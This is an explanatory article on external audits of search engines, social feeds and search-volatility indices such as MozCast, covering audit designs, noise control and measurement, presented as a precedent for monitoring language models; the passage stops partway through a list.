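# Outside audits of search engines and social platforms as a precedent for monitoring language models

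## What is an external algorithm audit, and why is it a precedent for watching language models?

In an algorithm audit, researchers send controlled or recorded inputs to a computer system and draw conclusions from its outputs, without needing to see its code. Since the early 2010s, academics, journalists and search marketers have run such audits on search engines, advertising systems and social media feeds, mostly without the companies' help. The method is relevant to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because companies offer them in much the same way. The model runs on the company's machines, and everyone else reaches it through an app or an API (an interface that lets programs send requests).

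Outside auditors of a search engine or social platform can see only what goes into the system and what comes out. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a handbook on the method, describes search and feed algorithms as changing constantly, often without notice, and leaving no record of what users saw. Past outputs are therefore lost unless somebody saved them. Hosted language models have the same problems, and the argument for monitoring them from outside starts there. The two kinds of system are also merging. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) documents that X, formerly Twitter, now uses its language model Grok to annotate, moderate and rank posts.

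An early case involving Google shows how quickly evidence can disappear. In 2010 the researcher Benjamin Edelman searched for health terms and found Google's own service, Google Health, in first place every time. Google had said publicly that it never hard-coded such preferences. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), a conference paper that shares its main title with the later handbook, recounts that after the finding drew publicity, Google modified its algorithm and its own services stopped coming first. After that change, only saved result pages could support Edelman's claim.

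### Where the method comes from

The word "audit" here comes from social science and has little to do with accounting. In the spring of 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sent about 300 white and 300 Black testers, in matched pairs, to shop for homes advertised in the newspapers of 40 metropolitan areas. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) showed discrimination against Black people in both sales and rentals. HUD's *Housing Discrimination Study Replication* (1991) describes the procedure. The two testers in a pair posed as homeseekers who differed only in race, answered the advertisements separately and recorded how the agents treated them. The 1977 study was the first national one of its kind, but there had been smaller ones in Southern California as early as 1955 and in Britain in 1967.

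A landlord who discriminates is unlikely to admit it to an interviewer. Gaddis (2018), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, describes the audit as a field experiment for questions that people answer in socially acceptable ways in surveys and interviews. Researchers can instead send pairs of applicants who differ only in race to enough landlords, and measure discrimination by the gap in how the applicants are treated.

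Researchers applied the same logic to hiring. In the best-known example, which Metaxa and colleagues take as their model, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job postings with fictitious résumés under white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Résumés allow a closer comparison than hired actors do, because a researcher can make two résumés equivalent apart from the name, while two people always differ in other ways too. Researchers can match scripted users on a website just as closely.

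The résumé study inspired Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, to test Google's advertisements in the same way. Sweeney collected the ads that appeared beside searches for more than 2,000 real names and found that they were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name sounded Black. The cause remained unclear. Advertisers might have targeted those names, or Google's system might have learned which wording drew more clicks.

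HUD wanted to know how common housing discrimination was across a market, and no single landlord mattered much, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets one company. Sandvig and colleagues therefore compared it to investigative reporting or a prosecution, and expected organized corporate opposition, "particularly so from the guilty". Algorithm auditors also need separate software for each platform, while a housing tester could walk into any agency.

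### A biased ranking before the web

Their example of what such an audit might look for comes from SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines built with IBM and launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were using SABRE terminals to book seats on most airlines, including American's competitors. Staff at American noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, even when a better one was further down. A group inside the company began practicing what employees called "screen science", choosing sorting criteria that matched features of American's own flights, such as particular connecting points.

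The manipulation grew cruder, and travel agents and rival airlines noticed that the top result was often an American Airlines flight that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The Civil Aeronautics Board and the Department of Justice opened antitrust investigations. American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny the practice and told Congress that giving preference to American's flights in the display was "the competitive raison d'etre" of the system. In 1984 the Board ruled that any person could ask for the criteria used to order the display and the weight given to each.

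Travel agents could spot SABRE's bias by looking at a screen. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would work for modern platforms, where each user may get different results and one odd recommendation can have many causes. Only a pattern across many queries and many kinds of user would count as evidence of bias, and finding one requires a carefully designed study.

### Five designs

They set out five, which differ mainly in how much the researcher controls.

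In a code audit, the researcher reads the program, as the 1984 rule allowed for SABRE. The researcher has no control over users or their inputs, and reading alone seldom reveals how a large system behaves. No company's code will contain an explicit instruction to discriminate, and harmful behaviour may appear only when the program runs on particular data. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did and ended up running data through it to find out. Full publication would also help spammers, which is why Reddit kept one piece secret.

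X has since provided a much larger test by releasing about 615,000 lines of its recommendation code. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to its source. They hit 13 dead ends, where the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out of the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For instance, the code marks down posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by a default factor of 0.75, but the live system may use a different number. Outsiders also cannot confirm that published code is the code that runs. Bekavac and Mayer still want more code access, arguing that tests of outputs can show that a system behaves in a certain way but never why.

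In a noninvasive user audit, users answer questions about what they saw, or agree to share their searches and results. The researcher controls only whom to ask, so the cause of a difference between groups is unclear. If poorer users report worse search results, the algorithm may be responsible, or those users may have searched for different things. The sample must also include enough of the people whom the system might treat badly. Memory is unreliable too, and in other survey research, self-reports have diverged from measured behaviour with error rates as high as 50%. Browser extensions that record the screen remove the memory problem, but they don't fix the sample or show what caused a difference.

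A scraping audit uses a script to automatically send repeated requests to a website or app and store the replies. The researcher decides what to ask and how often. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used a script to go through Netflix's web addresses and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. Scraping is well suited to this kind of description, but it cannot establish that a user's traits caused a result, because it does not use random assignment or vary who is asking. The script may also send requests that no real user would make.

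A sock puppet is a scripted account or browser that imitates a user. The researcher controls what the system learns about that user and can vary one trait at a time, which makes experiments possible again. A sock puppet can also take on traits that real people hesitate to discuss with researchers, such as HIV status or poverty. But a sock puppet audit cannot establish how much of what it finds happens to real people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), a British guide for regulators, calls sock puppets at best a proxy for individual users' experience. Enough false accounts might also disturb the system under study, though Sandvig and colleagues thought the big platforms were large enough to absorb them.

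The last design, the crowdsourced audit, uses people instead of a script. Researchers recruit testers, either as volunteers or through a paid-task site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and tell them what to search for or click on. Researchers control the instructions but have little control over the testers' histories, devices and habits, so two testers differ in more than the trait of interest, as they did in in-person housing tests. Assigned searches are also a weak guide to what testers would have looked up on their own.

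Sandvig and colleagues nonetheless judged crowdsourcing the most promising of the five, largely for legal reasons. Scripts and false accounts break most platforms' terms of service, and in 2014 using them risked a charge under US computer-crime law. The researchers thought sock puppets were unlikely to be workable "in very many important situations", unless a company with nothing to hide consented. A paid person with an ordinary account seemed far safer, although they found it absurd that the law might let that person carry out the same steps it forbade a program to perform.

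### What auditors have covered

That forecast was not very accurate. Two systematic reviews have counted the published audits: *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) and *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024). The revised version of *WEIRD Audits?* includes papers up to the end of 2024.

| | Bandy | Urman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 62 | 176 |
| Scraping without a simulated user | 30 | 87 |
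| Sock puppets or similar | 12 | 48 |
| Crowdsourcing | 16 | 32 |
| Tests through the platform's live functions | 3 | 10 |
| Code audits | 4 | 1 |
| Audits of Google | 30 | 67 (Search only) |
| Audits of YouTube | 5 | 31 |
| Audits of Facebook | 8 | 13 |

Crowdsourcing was slightly more common than sock puppets in the first count and much less common in the second. The two counts' categories do not match exactly. Urman and colleagues asked whether a study modelled a particular kind of user, regardless of the software it used. They also left out systems that the public cannot use directly, such as police tools, which helps to explain the fall in code audits. Even so, simulating users was clearly workable, and plain scraping, which supports the weakest causal claims, remained the most common method throughout. The row on live functions covers a design that the 2014 paper did not list, in which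 researchers use a platform's real features, typically by buying advertisements.

The field grew from one study in 2012 to more than 30 a year in 2023 and 2024, but its coverage is uneven. By the end of 2024, TikTok had five audits and Instagram had almost none. The United States featured in 100 of the 176 studies, and Germany, the second most studied country, featured in 24. Three quarters of the studies examined English-language material, five covered Mandarin Chinese, and none covered Hindi. These gaps limit what anyone can conclude about a platform as a whole, because even an identical algorithm draws on different content in each language and country.

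Both reviews searched for academic papers in English, so they miss audits by newspapers and the daily tracking of search rankings that marketing firms do for their clients. Studies of generative AI first appear in the counts in 2023 and total 13, seven of them on ChatGPT. Urman and colleagues suspect the true number is higher, since people who test language models tend not to call their work auditing.

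### One-off audits and monitoring

Most of these studies were one-off audits, in which researchers collected data for a limited period and then published how the system had behaved. Longitudinal monitoring means putting the same questions to a system at regular intervals and keeping the answers. Sending thousands of queries in a single afternoon does not qualify. The first round has to come before the change that the auditor hopes to detect, because the baseline can't be collected afterward.

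Neither review sorted its studies by duration, so there is no exact count of one-off audits. A few studies in the second review have "longitudinal" in their titles, including one by Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid on conspiracy videos on YouTube. But Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, describe the usual practice as ad hoc and single-shot. They tried to repeat earlier sock puppet audits of TikTok more than three and a half years after the main one. The site had changed so much that they had to rewrite the software, and the replication took about nine person-months.

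The results had also changed. In the earlier work, following an account had the strongest influence on what TikTok showed next. In early 2025, how long the user watched a video mattered most, and following no longer seemed to work on the web version, even for ordinary accounts. Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their own tests within a short period and found no significant differences, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But they could not tell how much of the shift came from TikTok's algorithm and how much from new content or their own changes to the method. A different choice of metric alone could produce completely different findings. The two studies were also too far apart to show when the change happened. A small test repeated every week would have narrowed the date to within a week, even if the cause stayed unclear.

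Cost is probably the main reason so few people have done this. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) notes that auditors must build separate software agents for each platform and adjust them for each new question. Monitoring also requires updating the agents whenever a platform changes its pages. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues called for an "algorithm observatory" with the money and staff to audit platforms routinely. Regulators also face a legal complication. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that some audit methods may count as monitoring rather than a single audit, and that legislation would have to permit them explicitly. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) favours year-long reviews, which European law expects, over snapshots, but warns that auditors may end up with more evidence than they have time to examine.

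## How do auditors separate personalization from noise in search results?

Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their TikTok tests to see how much the results varied by chance. Auditors of search engines had faced the same problem more than a decade earlier. Two people who type the same words into Google at the same moment may get different results because Google personalizes them, or for reasons unrelated to who they are. The writer Eli Pariser showed that during the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests while others got links to travel agencies. He took this as evidence of a "filter bubble", in which a search engine hides whatever it predicts a user won't want, but the example can't show what caused the difference, since two users with identical histories might also have received different results.

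*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2013) described a way to separate personalization from noise in Google's results. The researchers create several accounts that differ in a single trait, send the same queries from all of them once a day, and save and compare the result pages. Most of the work is keeping everything else the same. An extended version (2017) added Bing and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track users and so served as a baseline.

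### Where the noise comes from

Search companies constantly update their index, the stored copy of the web that a query runs against, so the same query can return new pages a little later. The researchers therefore had every account send each query at the same moment. Google also runs many data centres, and their tests had shown that different centres could return different results. To avoid this, they edited a file on their machine so all traffic went to one Google address.

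Search engines guess a user's location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, so all the accounts in an experiment used addresses from one small block unless the experiment was testing location. Companies also run A/B tests, in which they show altered results to some users and measure whether those users click more. An outsider cannot opt out of these tests or find out which accounts are in them.

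A query can also affect the results of the next one, which the researchers called the carry-over effect. They searched from a Boston address for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters", and Google returned results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii as well as the Boston shop. To find out how long the effect lasted, they used one browser to search for a first term, wait, and then search for a second, while another browser searched only for the second. They did this 50 times with different pairs of terms and different waits. When "touring" followed "test" within ten minutes, the two browsers shared only about seven results out of ten, because Google had added pages about Turing tests. After ten minutes the effect disappeared, so the team left 11 minutes between queries. At that pace, 120 queries take 22 hours. Bing and DuckDuckGo showed no carry-over, but the researchers used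 the same wait for all three search engines.

These precautions did not catch everything. The team had rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia, and nine of them kept receiving results with British web addresses, apparently because Google had located them in the United Kingdom. The researchers discovered this by reading the result pages, and stopped using Amazon's machines. If a test account had run on one of the nine and its control on a machine that Google located correctly, the mistake would have looked like strong personalization.

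### The duplicate account

Synchronized queries and fixed addresses don't remove noise from A/B tests or unknown sources. To measure this noise, Hannák and colleagues added a control account set up exactly like one of the test accounts, so an experiment on a trait with x possible values needs x + 1 accounts. Google offered three choices of gender at sign-up, so the gender test used four accounts: one male, one "other" and two female. The two female accounts did the same things at the same time, so any difference between their pages had to be noise. If the difference between the male account's pages and a female account's was larger than this noise, the researchers could attribute the excess to gender.

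The subtraction assumes that noise affects every account in the same way. If Google put one account into an A/B test for a month, its results would differ from the control's every day, and auditors would count the difference as personalization. More duplicates would reduce this risk, but auditors would have to create and maintain each additional account.

### Putting a number on the difference

The Jaccard index measures how much the links on two pages overlap, regardless of order. It is the number of links that appear on both pages divided by the number of distinct links across the two, so it runs from 0 (no links in common) to 1 (the same links). The 2013 paper paired it with edit distance, which accounts for order and is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring links needed to turn one list into the other.

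In the invented example below, each letter stands for a link and each row is a page of ten links. The last three columns compare each page with the control's page.

| Account | Results in order | Jaccard index | Edit distance | Ranks that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A B C D E F G H I J | | | |
| Duplicate of the control | A B C D E F G H J I | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Test account 1 | A C B D E F G H I K | 0.82 | 2 | 3 |
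| Test account 2 | K A B C D E F G H I | 0.82 | 2 | 10 |

Test account 1 and the control share nine of eleven distinct links, an overlap of 0.82. Two edits, swapping B with C and replacing J with K, turn one list into the other. But the duplicate differs from the control by one edit even though the two accounts are identical, which leaves only one edit to attribute to the trait. A single query proves very little, so auditors average over many queries and days.

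Test account 2 has one new link at the top, which pushes every other link down one place. Its Jaccard index and edit distance match those of test account 1, but all ten ranks differ. Hannák and colleagues used this rank-by-rank comparison for their headline figures, so those figures can be much larger than the share of links that were new or missing. This method may also help explain why they found more personalization further down the page, since a new link at rank 3 also shifts the links below it.

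### What the Northeastern team found

The main figures come from 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, whom the team paid $2 each through Mechanical Turk to open a web page that automatically ran 80 searches. The searches passed through the team's proxy, a server that relays traffic. For each search, the proxy sent the same query at the same time from two newly made accounts, and the difference between those two accounts' results measured the noise. On Google, participants' results differed from a new account's 11.7 percentage points more often than the new accounts' results differed from each other. On Bing, the gap was 15.8 points.

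The most personalized Google queries included the names of shops, such as Gap and Home Depot, and political terms such as "human rights". The least personalized were mostly factual, like "what is gout". When the researchers read the pages, they found that most of Google's personalization had to do with location.

The researchers called their figures a lower bound because participants might have seen more personalization on Google's encrypted site. That site refused connections through a proxy, so participants had to use the unencrypted one, where Google disabled some kinds of personalization.

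This is reasonable, but the mismatch could also have pushed up Google's figure of 11.7 points, because the new accounts did use the encrypted site. In a seven-day pilot with browsers that had no history, two encrypted pages had an average Jaccard index of 0.998, while an encrypted and an unencrypted page had 0.95, or roughly one replaced link on every fourth page. Subtracting the difference between two encrypted accounts does not remove this effect of encryption. Hannák and colleagues judged the effect to be smaller than the noise, but their numbers support this only for the order of the links, not for which links appeared.

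To find out what triggered personalization, the team turned to scripted accounts, whose whole history they knew. Each account ran 120 queries a day for 30 days (seven days in the first version). The queries came from Google's list of popular searches for 2011 and from the health site WebMD. Only two traits had a measurable effect:

- **Being logged in.** On Google this did not change which links appeared, but it moved about two of them compared with a browser that kept no cookies. On Bing, cookies affected the links themselves as well as their order.
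- **Location.** The team compared accounts in ten US states. The average Jaccard index was 0.91 on Google, or about one replaced link on every second page, and 0.87 on Bing. The average edit distance on Google was 2.12. (The 2017 version prints 2.12 as Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that cannot exceed 1, so the 2013 version is the one to trust here.) DuckDuckGo's results were essentially the same everywhere.

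Browser, operating system, age and gender made no measurable difference to the results. More surprisingly, neither did an account's history. Accounts that searched, clicked and browsed like members of various demographic groups for 30 days still got the same results as accounts that had done none of this. The researchers suspected that these histories were too varied for a search engine to use, so they assigned each of ten accounts a news site. Each account ran 24 news searches a day and clicked on its site whenever it appeared, but the site did not rise in that account's rankings.

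Their best guess was that Google and Bing used an account's history only for carry-over, which for Bing, where they had found no carry-over, would mean not at all. They warned that they could not rule out personalization, since they had tested a limited set of traits and queries. *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization* (Hoang, Spognardi and colleagues, 2015) reports a smaller experiment with a similar result. Google accounts searched for 134 terms about two Italian football clubs and then for vague ones such as "next match". Six of 25 test queries gave different results, but none of the differences concerned the clubs.

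The amount of noise can depend on the type of query. In *Location, Location, Location*, Kliman-Silver, Hannák and colleagues (2015) gave Google's mobile site false GPS coordinates for 59 places, some about a mile apart and some in different states. They sent every query twice from every place and treated differences between the two results as noise. Unlike in the earlier study, they found Google's results noisy, especially for local terms such as "school". Maps caused about a quarter of that noise, mostly because one page had a map and its duplicate had none. After subtracting the noise, they still found 6 to 10 links in a different order between places for local queries, on pages of 12 to 22 links. For politicians and controversial topics, the differences between places barely exceeded the noise. An auditor who used the noise from political queries to correct results for local ones would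 have overstated the effect of location.

### Running hundreds of agents

The Northeastern team ran its scripted browsers on one machine. Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, used up to 720 sock puppets, which they call virtual agents, on rented machines in up to six regions. Between February 2020 and May 2021 they collected data 15 times from eight search engines, including Baidu in China and Yandex in Russia. Each agent was an ordinary browser with an extension that typed a query, scrolled down and clicked through the result pages.

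To keep the agents in step, the extension started each search exactly on the minute and began a new round every seven minutes. Each round was designed to finish within four minutes, which left time to recover from a slow connection. Between rounds, the extension deleted cookies and other stored data. In later versions, each agent also switched to a different search engine after every round. This reduced the number of requests each company received from an address, and it meant that when a machine failed, the lost data was spread across all the engines instead of coming from just one.

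Ulloa and colleagues measured coverage, the share of agents that saved at least one page of the results they were sent to collect. It was often above 90%, but the failures are instructive:

- Yandex limited the number of searches from one address and then demanded a captcha, a test meant to keep out bots. The team eventually settled for the first page of its text and news results.
- Google detected the agents more often in Chrome than in Firefox. In one collection, coverage of its main results was 30% in Chrome and 99% in Firefox.
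- The 720 agents sent more data than the team's server could receive. Coverage of Google's image results in Chrome fell to 15%.
- After the 2020 US election, the team monitored three queries for several days with only 20 agents. When a machine failed and did not recover, all its later rounds were lost, and coverage of Baidu in Firefox came to 3%.

Losses like these can bias a comparison as well as reduce the data available for it. If Google blocks Chrome agents more often than Firefox agents, the remaining Chrome data may come from unusual machines or times.

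Some failures leave a page that looks normal. Search companies changed their layouts without notice, which can break a parser, the program that extracts links from a page. Ulloa and colleagues therefore recommend saving the complete page and extracting the links later, so that no data is lost if the parser breaks. Search engines also rewrote queries. One changed "protesta" (Spanish for "protest") to "protestant", so the agent collected results for the wrong word.

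When auditors track results over time, repairing the scraper can change the results in ways that look like a change in the search engine. Ulloa and colleagues delayed fixing how their agents deleted cookies, partly because the fix might have made new collections inconsistent with old ones. They also published a log of every version change that could have affected the results.

### Does the 2013 picture still hold?

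Of two recent studies, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) has the better test of location. Grossman, Smith and colleagues, who collected their main data in December 2025, sent each of 100 queries twice at the same time from every combination of two cities (Newark and Austin) and two kinds of device. For ordinary Google results, two identical requests had an average Jaccard index of only 0.78. Changing the city lowered it to 0.76, and changing the device lowered it to 0.69.

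So the noise was about ten times as large as the effect of moving between these two cities. An auditor who compared Newark with Austin without duplicates would have attributed to location a difference that was almost entirely noise. In the Northeastern pilot, identical browsers scored 0.998. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Grossman and colleagues used other queries and collected the results through a commercial service, SerpAPI, but the gap is very large. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), which studied questions about pregnancy and baby care, also found no significant differences across five US cities.

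For *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), Damião, Reis and colleagues used scripted browsers to search Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo from Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York in spring 2024. Results differed more between countries than within them, particularly for queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict. The difference was largest on DuckDuckGo, where the Northeastern team had found no effect of location within the United States.

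Both recent studies measure similarity with rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to the top of the page. At each depth d, the auditor multiplies the share of the top d links that the two lists have in common by (1 − p) × p^(d−1), then adds up the results for all depths. The auditor chooses p, and a lower p puts more weight on the first few links. Damião and colleagues used 0.7, and Grossman and colleagues used 0.9. Swapping the top two links in one of two identical lists lowers the score from 1 to 0.7 with the first setting and to 0.9 with the second, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

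Damião and colleagues contradict the 2013 result on browsing history. Before searching, some of their browsers visited 20 local news pages, either about the conflict or about everyday subjects such as sports and recipes. Results varied more with a browsing history than without one, although the increase was significant only for Google. None of the browsers had a Google account, and Google says it personalizes results only for people who are logged in.

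This is some evidence that Google now uses browsing history, but the test used only ten queries, all about one conflict. Each browser also drew its 20 pages at random from a list, so two browsers with the "same" history had probably loaded different articles and were not true duplicates. The Northeastern accounts were American and ran mostly everyday queries, so both findings could be correct.

The effect of being logged in is also unsettled. Grossman and colleagues compared a signed-in browser with their automated collection and found an average RBO of 0.79. Two automated collections scored 0.81 against each other, and the researchers concluded that automated results represent what real users see. But two collections from the signed-in browser scored 0.89. Signing in lowers the score by only 0.02 if the automated pair is used as the noise level, and by 0.10 if the signed-in pair is used.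 The automated pair also came from two different cities, which would have lowered its score a little. The study can't settle the matter because all the signed-in data came from one researcher's laptop.

*Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) reviews earlier audits and reports only limited evidence of a filter bubble in Google Search. The Northeastern team's later work, listed on the Algorithm Auditing Research Group's *Auditing Algorithms @ Northeastern*, found no sign that personalization creates filter bubbles there, though the partisan slant of results varied by query and rank. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) found that personalization varied by date as well as by query and user in the month after Donald Trump's first inauguration.

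Generated answers are noisier than ranked links. Grossman and colleagues made identical requests twice and compared the sources behind the answers using the Jaccard index, where 1 means identical sets. The average was 0.66 for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, and 0.46 for the Gemini model. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generative search on Reddit, therefore recommends that auditors repeat every query and include the variation between runs in the uncertainty they report.

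## What did the daily search volatility indices measure, and how reliable were they?

Auditors of personalization compare the results different users get at the same moment, but people whose income depends on Google rankings have long wanted to compare one day's results with the next. Moz, which sells software to search marketers, puts their question as "Did Google change, or was it just me?" When a website drops in the results, its owner needs to know whether Google changed its ranking system or something is wrong with the site.

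In 2012 Moz, then called SEOmoz, launched MozCast, a volatility index that summarizes in one daily number how much search rankings for a fixed set of queries changed since the day before. Several other marketing firms publish similar indices. Google does not announce most of its changes, so these indices have long tested whether outsiders can detect unannounced changes from outputs alone.

Marketers had few other ways to tell when Google had changed its search algorithm. According to notes by the agency Hive Digital on the launch talk, MozCast's creator, Peter Meyers, pointed out that there had been only about 20 named updates between 2003 and 2012, although Google's Eric Schmidt had told Congress of 516 changes in 2010 alone. To spot the rest, people read the forums where site owners complain. *SEOmoz Tries To Automate Google Update Notifications With MozCast* (2012), a Search Engine Roundtable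 article, describes how its writer had for years judged from the volume of complaints whether something big had happened. Meyers objected that nobody could reliably recognize an abnormal day because nobody knew what a normal one looked like.

### From rankings to a temperature

*Announcing MozCast* (Meyers, writing as Dr. Pete, 2012) describes the method. A program sent Google the same 1,000 queries every day, at roughly the same time and from roughly the same place. Meyers had picked the queries by hand, avoiding obviously local ones and spreading them evenly across five bands of popularity. The program compared the top ten unpaid results for each query with the previous day's and gave the query a score called Delta10. MozCast averaged the 1,000 scores and multiplied the result by 28 to get a "temperature", which was about 70°F on an average day.

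The multiplier only scales the mean Delta10 to resemble a temperature. Dividing by it gives a mean Delta10 of 2.5 for an average 70°F day and about 4.0 for MozCast's record 113°F day in June 2013. The record day had about 60% more movement than an average one.

The launch post describes Delta10 as the rate of change across the top ten but gives no formula, so the table below uses an invented toy version. Each page in today's top ten scores the number of places it has moved since yesterday, or 10 if it is new, and the toy Delta10 is the mean of the ten scores. Moz's formula must have been different, because the launch post gives a range of 1 to 10 and the toy score starts at 0. In the table's example, yesterday's top ten were pages A to J, in alphabetical order.

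| Today's results | Toy Delta10 | Multiplied by 28 | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E F G H I K | 1.0 | 28°F | 0.99 |
| B A D C F E H G J I | 1.0 | 28°F | 0.82 |
| K A B C D E F G H I | 1.9 | 53°F | 0.71 |

In the first row, one new page has replaced the last result. In the second, every page has swapped places with a neighbour. Both rows have the same toy temperature, although a site owner would care a great deal about the difference between them.

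The last column gives the rank-biased overlap described earlier, but with all ten depths counted equally. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) uses this formula to measure stability, and anyone can recompute the scores. The first two rows have different scores, but another pair of quite different changes could still produce the same score.

Averaging over queries loses more information. In the toy version, 250 queries with ten new results each and 750 with no change give a mean of 2.5, or 70°F. A moderate reshuffle of the results for all 1,000 queries also gives 70°F. An update that replaced only the results for health queries could therefore produce the same temperature as an average day.

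Such an update could go unnoticed because results changed so much on ordinary days. According to the launch talk, 79.7% of result pages changed every 24 hours during a normal period in May and June 2012. *4 Lessons From a Year of MozCast Data* (BenMorel86, 2013) analysed 15 months of readings and found a mean of 68.1°F and a standard deviation of 10.7. Fourteen days were above 100°F, while a bell curve with the same mean and spread would have produced about one. Either occasional large updates or occasional faults in the data collection would explain these high readings.

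### What else moves the number

Rankings can change a lot even when the ranking system doesn't, because the web itself changes. In a study whose abstract appeared on infoDOCKET, researchers sent Google seven queries about news events, such as "hurricane harvey", every day for more than seven months in 2017 and 2018. On average, between 21% and 54% of the stories on the first five pages of results were replaced each day, depending on the query. An index with many news-related queries would therefore show high volatility during a busy news week.

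Grossman and colleagues found that identical, simultaneous requests could return different results, and a day-to-day comparison also counts this noise as change. Moz's descriptions of MozCast don't mention any duplicate queries to measure it. If Moz had sent even a tenth of its queries twice each day, it could have estimated how much of the usual 70°F was noise.

The other indices handle these problems differently. AccuRanker told Search Engine Roundtable in January 2016 that its index followed almost 30,000 randomly chosen queries around the world and averaged the movements in the top 100 results. This was easier before Google withdrew pages of 100 results. Tracking 100 results catches a site's fall from 15th place to 60th, which a top-ten index misses, but it also includes a lot of movement that few searchers will see. MozCast had grown to 10,000 queries by 2020, and in 2024 they covered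 20 industries and five US cities. DataForSEO's *SERP Volatility Index* checks a fixed list of queries on both Google and Bing and reports a score from 1 to 10, using a formula the company does not disclose.

SEOJuice uses the positions that Google reports to site owners through Search Console, rather than scraping results. It covers about 101 websites a day and ranks each day's reading against the past year. It flags a spike when a day's reading passes the 95th percentile of the previous month or rises at least 30% from the day before. The percentile rule adapts to a changing baseline, but if daily readings varied only by chance, it would still flag roughly one day in twenty.

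MozCast uses a fixed scale, which has the opposite weakness. Search Engine Journal lists readings below 70°F as normal and above 90°F as high. If everyday movement in rankings increases, the index can stay "high" for weeks without any particular event causing it.

### Do the spikes match Google's updates?

Testing an index requires an independent record of when Google changed something. Google made 4,725 changes to search in 2022, or about 13 a day, according to Search Engine Land's *Google algorithm updates*. Almost any spike will therefore coincide with some change, so a match doesn't show that the index is reliable. A stricter test, which an index could fail, is whether its spikes coincide with the updates large enough for Google to confirm.

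Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of that claim, with counts of hits, misses and false alarms. Similarweb's *Google Algorithm Updates* probably comes closest. It lists confirmed and unconfirmed updates beside scores from the company's own index, but it omits the days when the index spiked and nothing else happened, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. A proper test would fix a threshold in advance and apply it to every day over several years. It would also have to account for how long updates last, because if confirmed updates were under way on a quarter of all days, a quarter of randomly placed spikes would count as hits.

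The evidence that does exist is a collection of separate cases, mostly from the trade press. They are likely to over-represent striking days.

The indices were good at detecting Google's core updates, the broad revisions of its ranking system that it announces by name. Moz reported that the January 2020 core update and the four before it all produced readings well above MozCast's average, though it added that "not all named updates are measurable". Search Engine Land's *Google's May 2020 core update was big and broad* (2020) reported that data from several companies showed another large update. MozCast peaked at 112.6°F, but Moz noted that the average for the previous 30 days had already been 89.3°F, which is almost "high" on the published scale. The peak was about 23 degrees above that recent average and 43 above the nominal 70°F.

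The June 2013 record is harder to classify. MozCast showed 113°F and then 120°F later that week. Search Engine Roundtable's *MozCast Shows Huge Google Update But SEOs Don't Agree* (2013) reported that two rival tools had shown a normal day and that the forums were unusually quiet. Its writer was "99% certain" that there had been no major ranking change. Yet Google's Matt Cutts had said that an update was rolling out over several weeks, and BenMorel86 later linked that update to a fall in the number of results whose web address partly matched the query. Google may well have made a change that few site owners noticed. The rival tools' normal readings count against this, but those tools used different queries.

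Another spike was certainly false. In activitysuper's *MozCast metrics*, a thread on Moz's forum, a user asked what had caused a big movement the day before. Meyers replied that Google had made subtle changes to the code of its result pages in early December, which Moz had not noticed at first. Moz then changed its collection program to cope, which raised the temperature. Ulloa and colleagues later worried about the same problem when they delayed repairs to their own search agents. Anyone who saw only the daily number could not have distinguished Moz's repair from a Google update.

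Meyers lost confidence in the index in 2017, when it stayed above 100°F for a month. In another forum thread, TaylorRHawkins's *Can we discuss Moz's Forecast?*, he wrote that there were no obvious errors, but he couldn't tell whether Google had become more changeable or Moz's data noisier. He could see which queries had changed most, but found it "nearly impossible" to work out from them how the algorithm had moved, because too much was changing every day, including things outside the algorithm. A user suggested adjusting the scale to the new normal. Moz had unpublished moving averages, but Meyers thought most of them smoothed the data too much.

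In September 2023 the indices appear to have missed an update. That July, Search Engine Roundtable's *Did Google Search Volatility Break Rank Tracking Tools?* (2023) had reported that many tools were showing numbers they had never shown before. Google then released its "helpful content" update, site owners reported heavy changes, and the tools went calm. Search Engine Roundtable's *Theories On Why The Google Tracking Tools Show Calm Volatility & Weather* (2023) collected three explanations:

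- Meyers wondered whether a flood of AI-generated pages had caused the movement over the summer.
- Mordy Oberstein, a consultant to the index publisher Semrush, suspected that Google had been testing the update for months, and admitted to having "0 proof".
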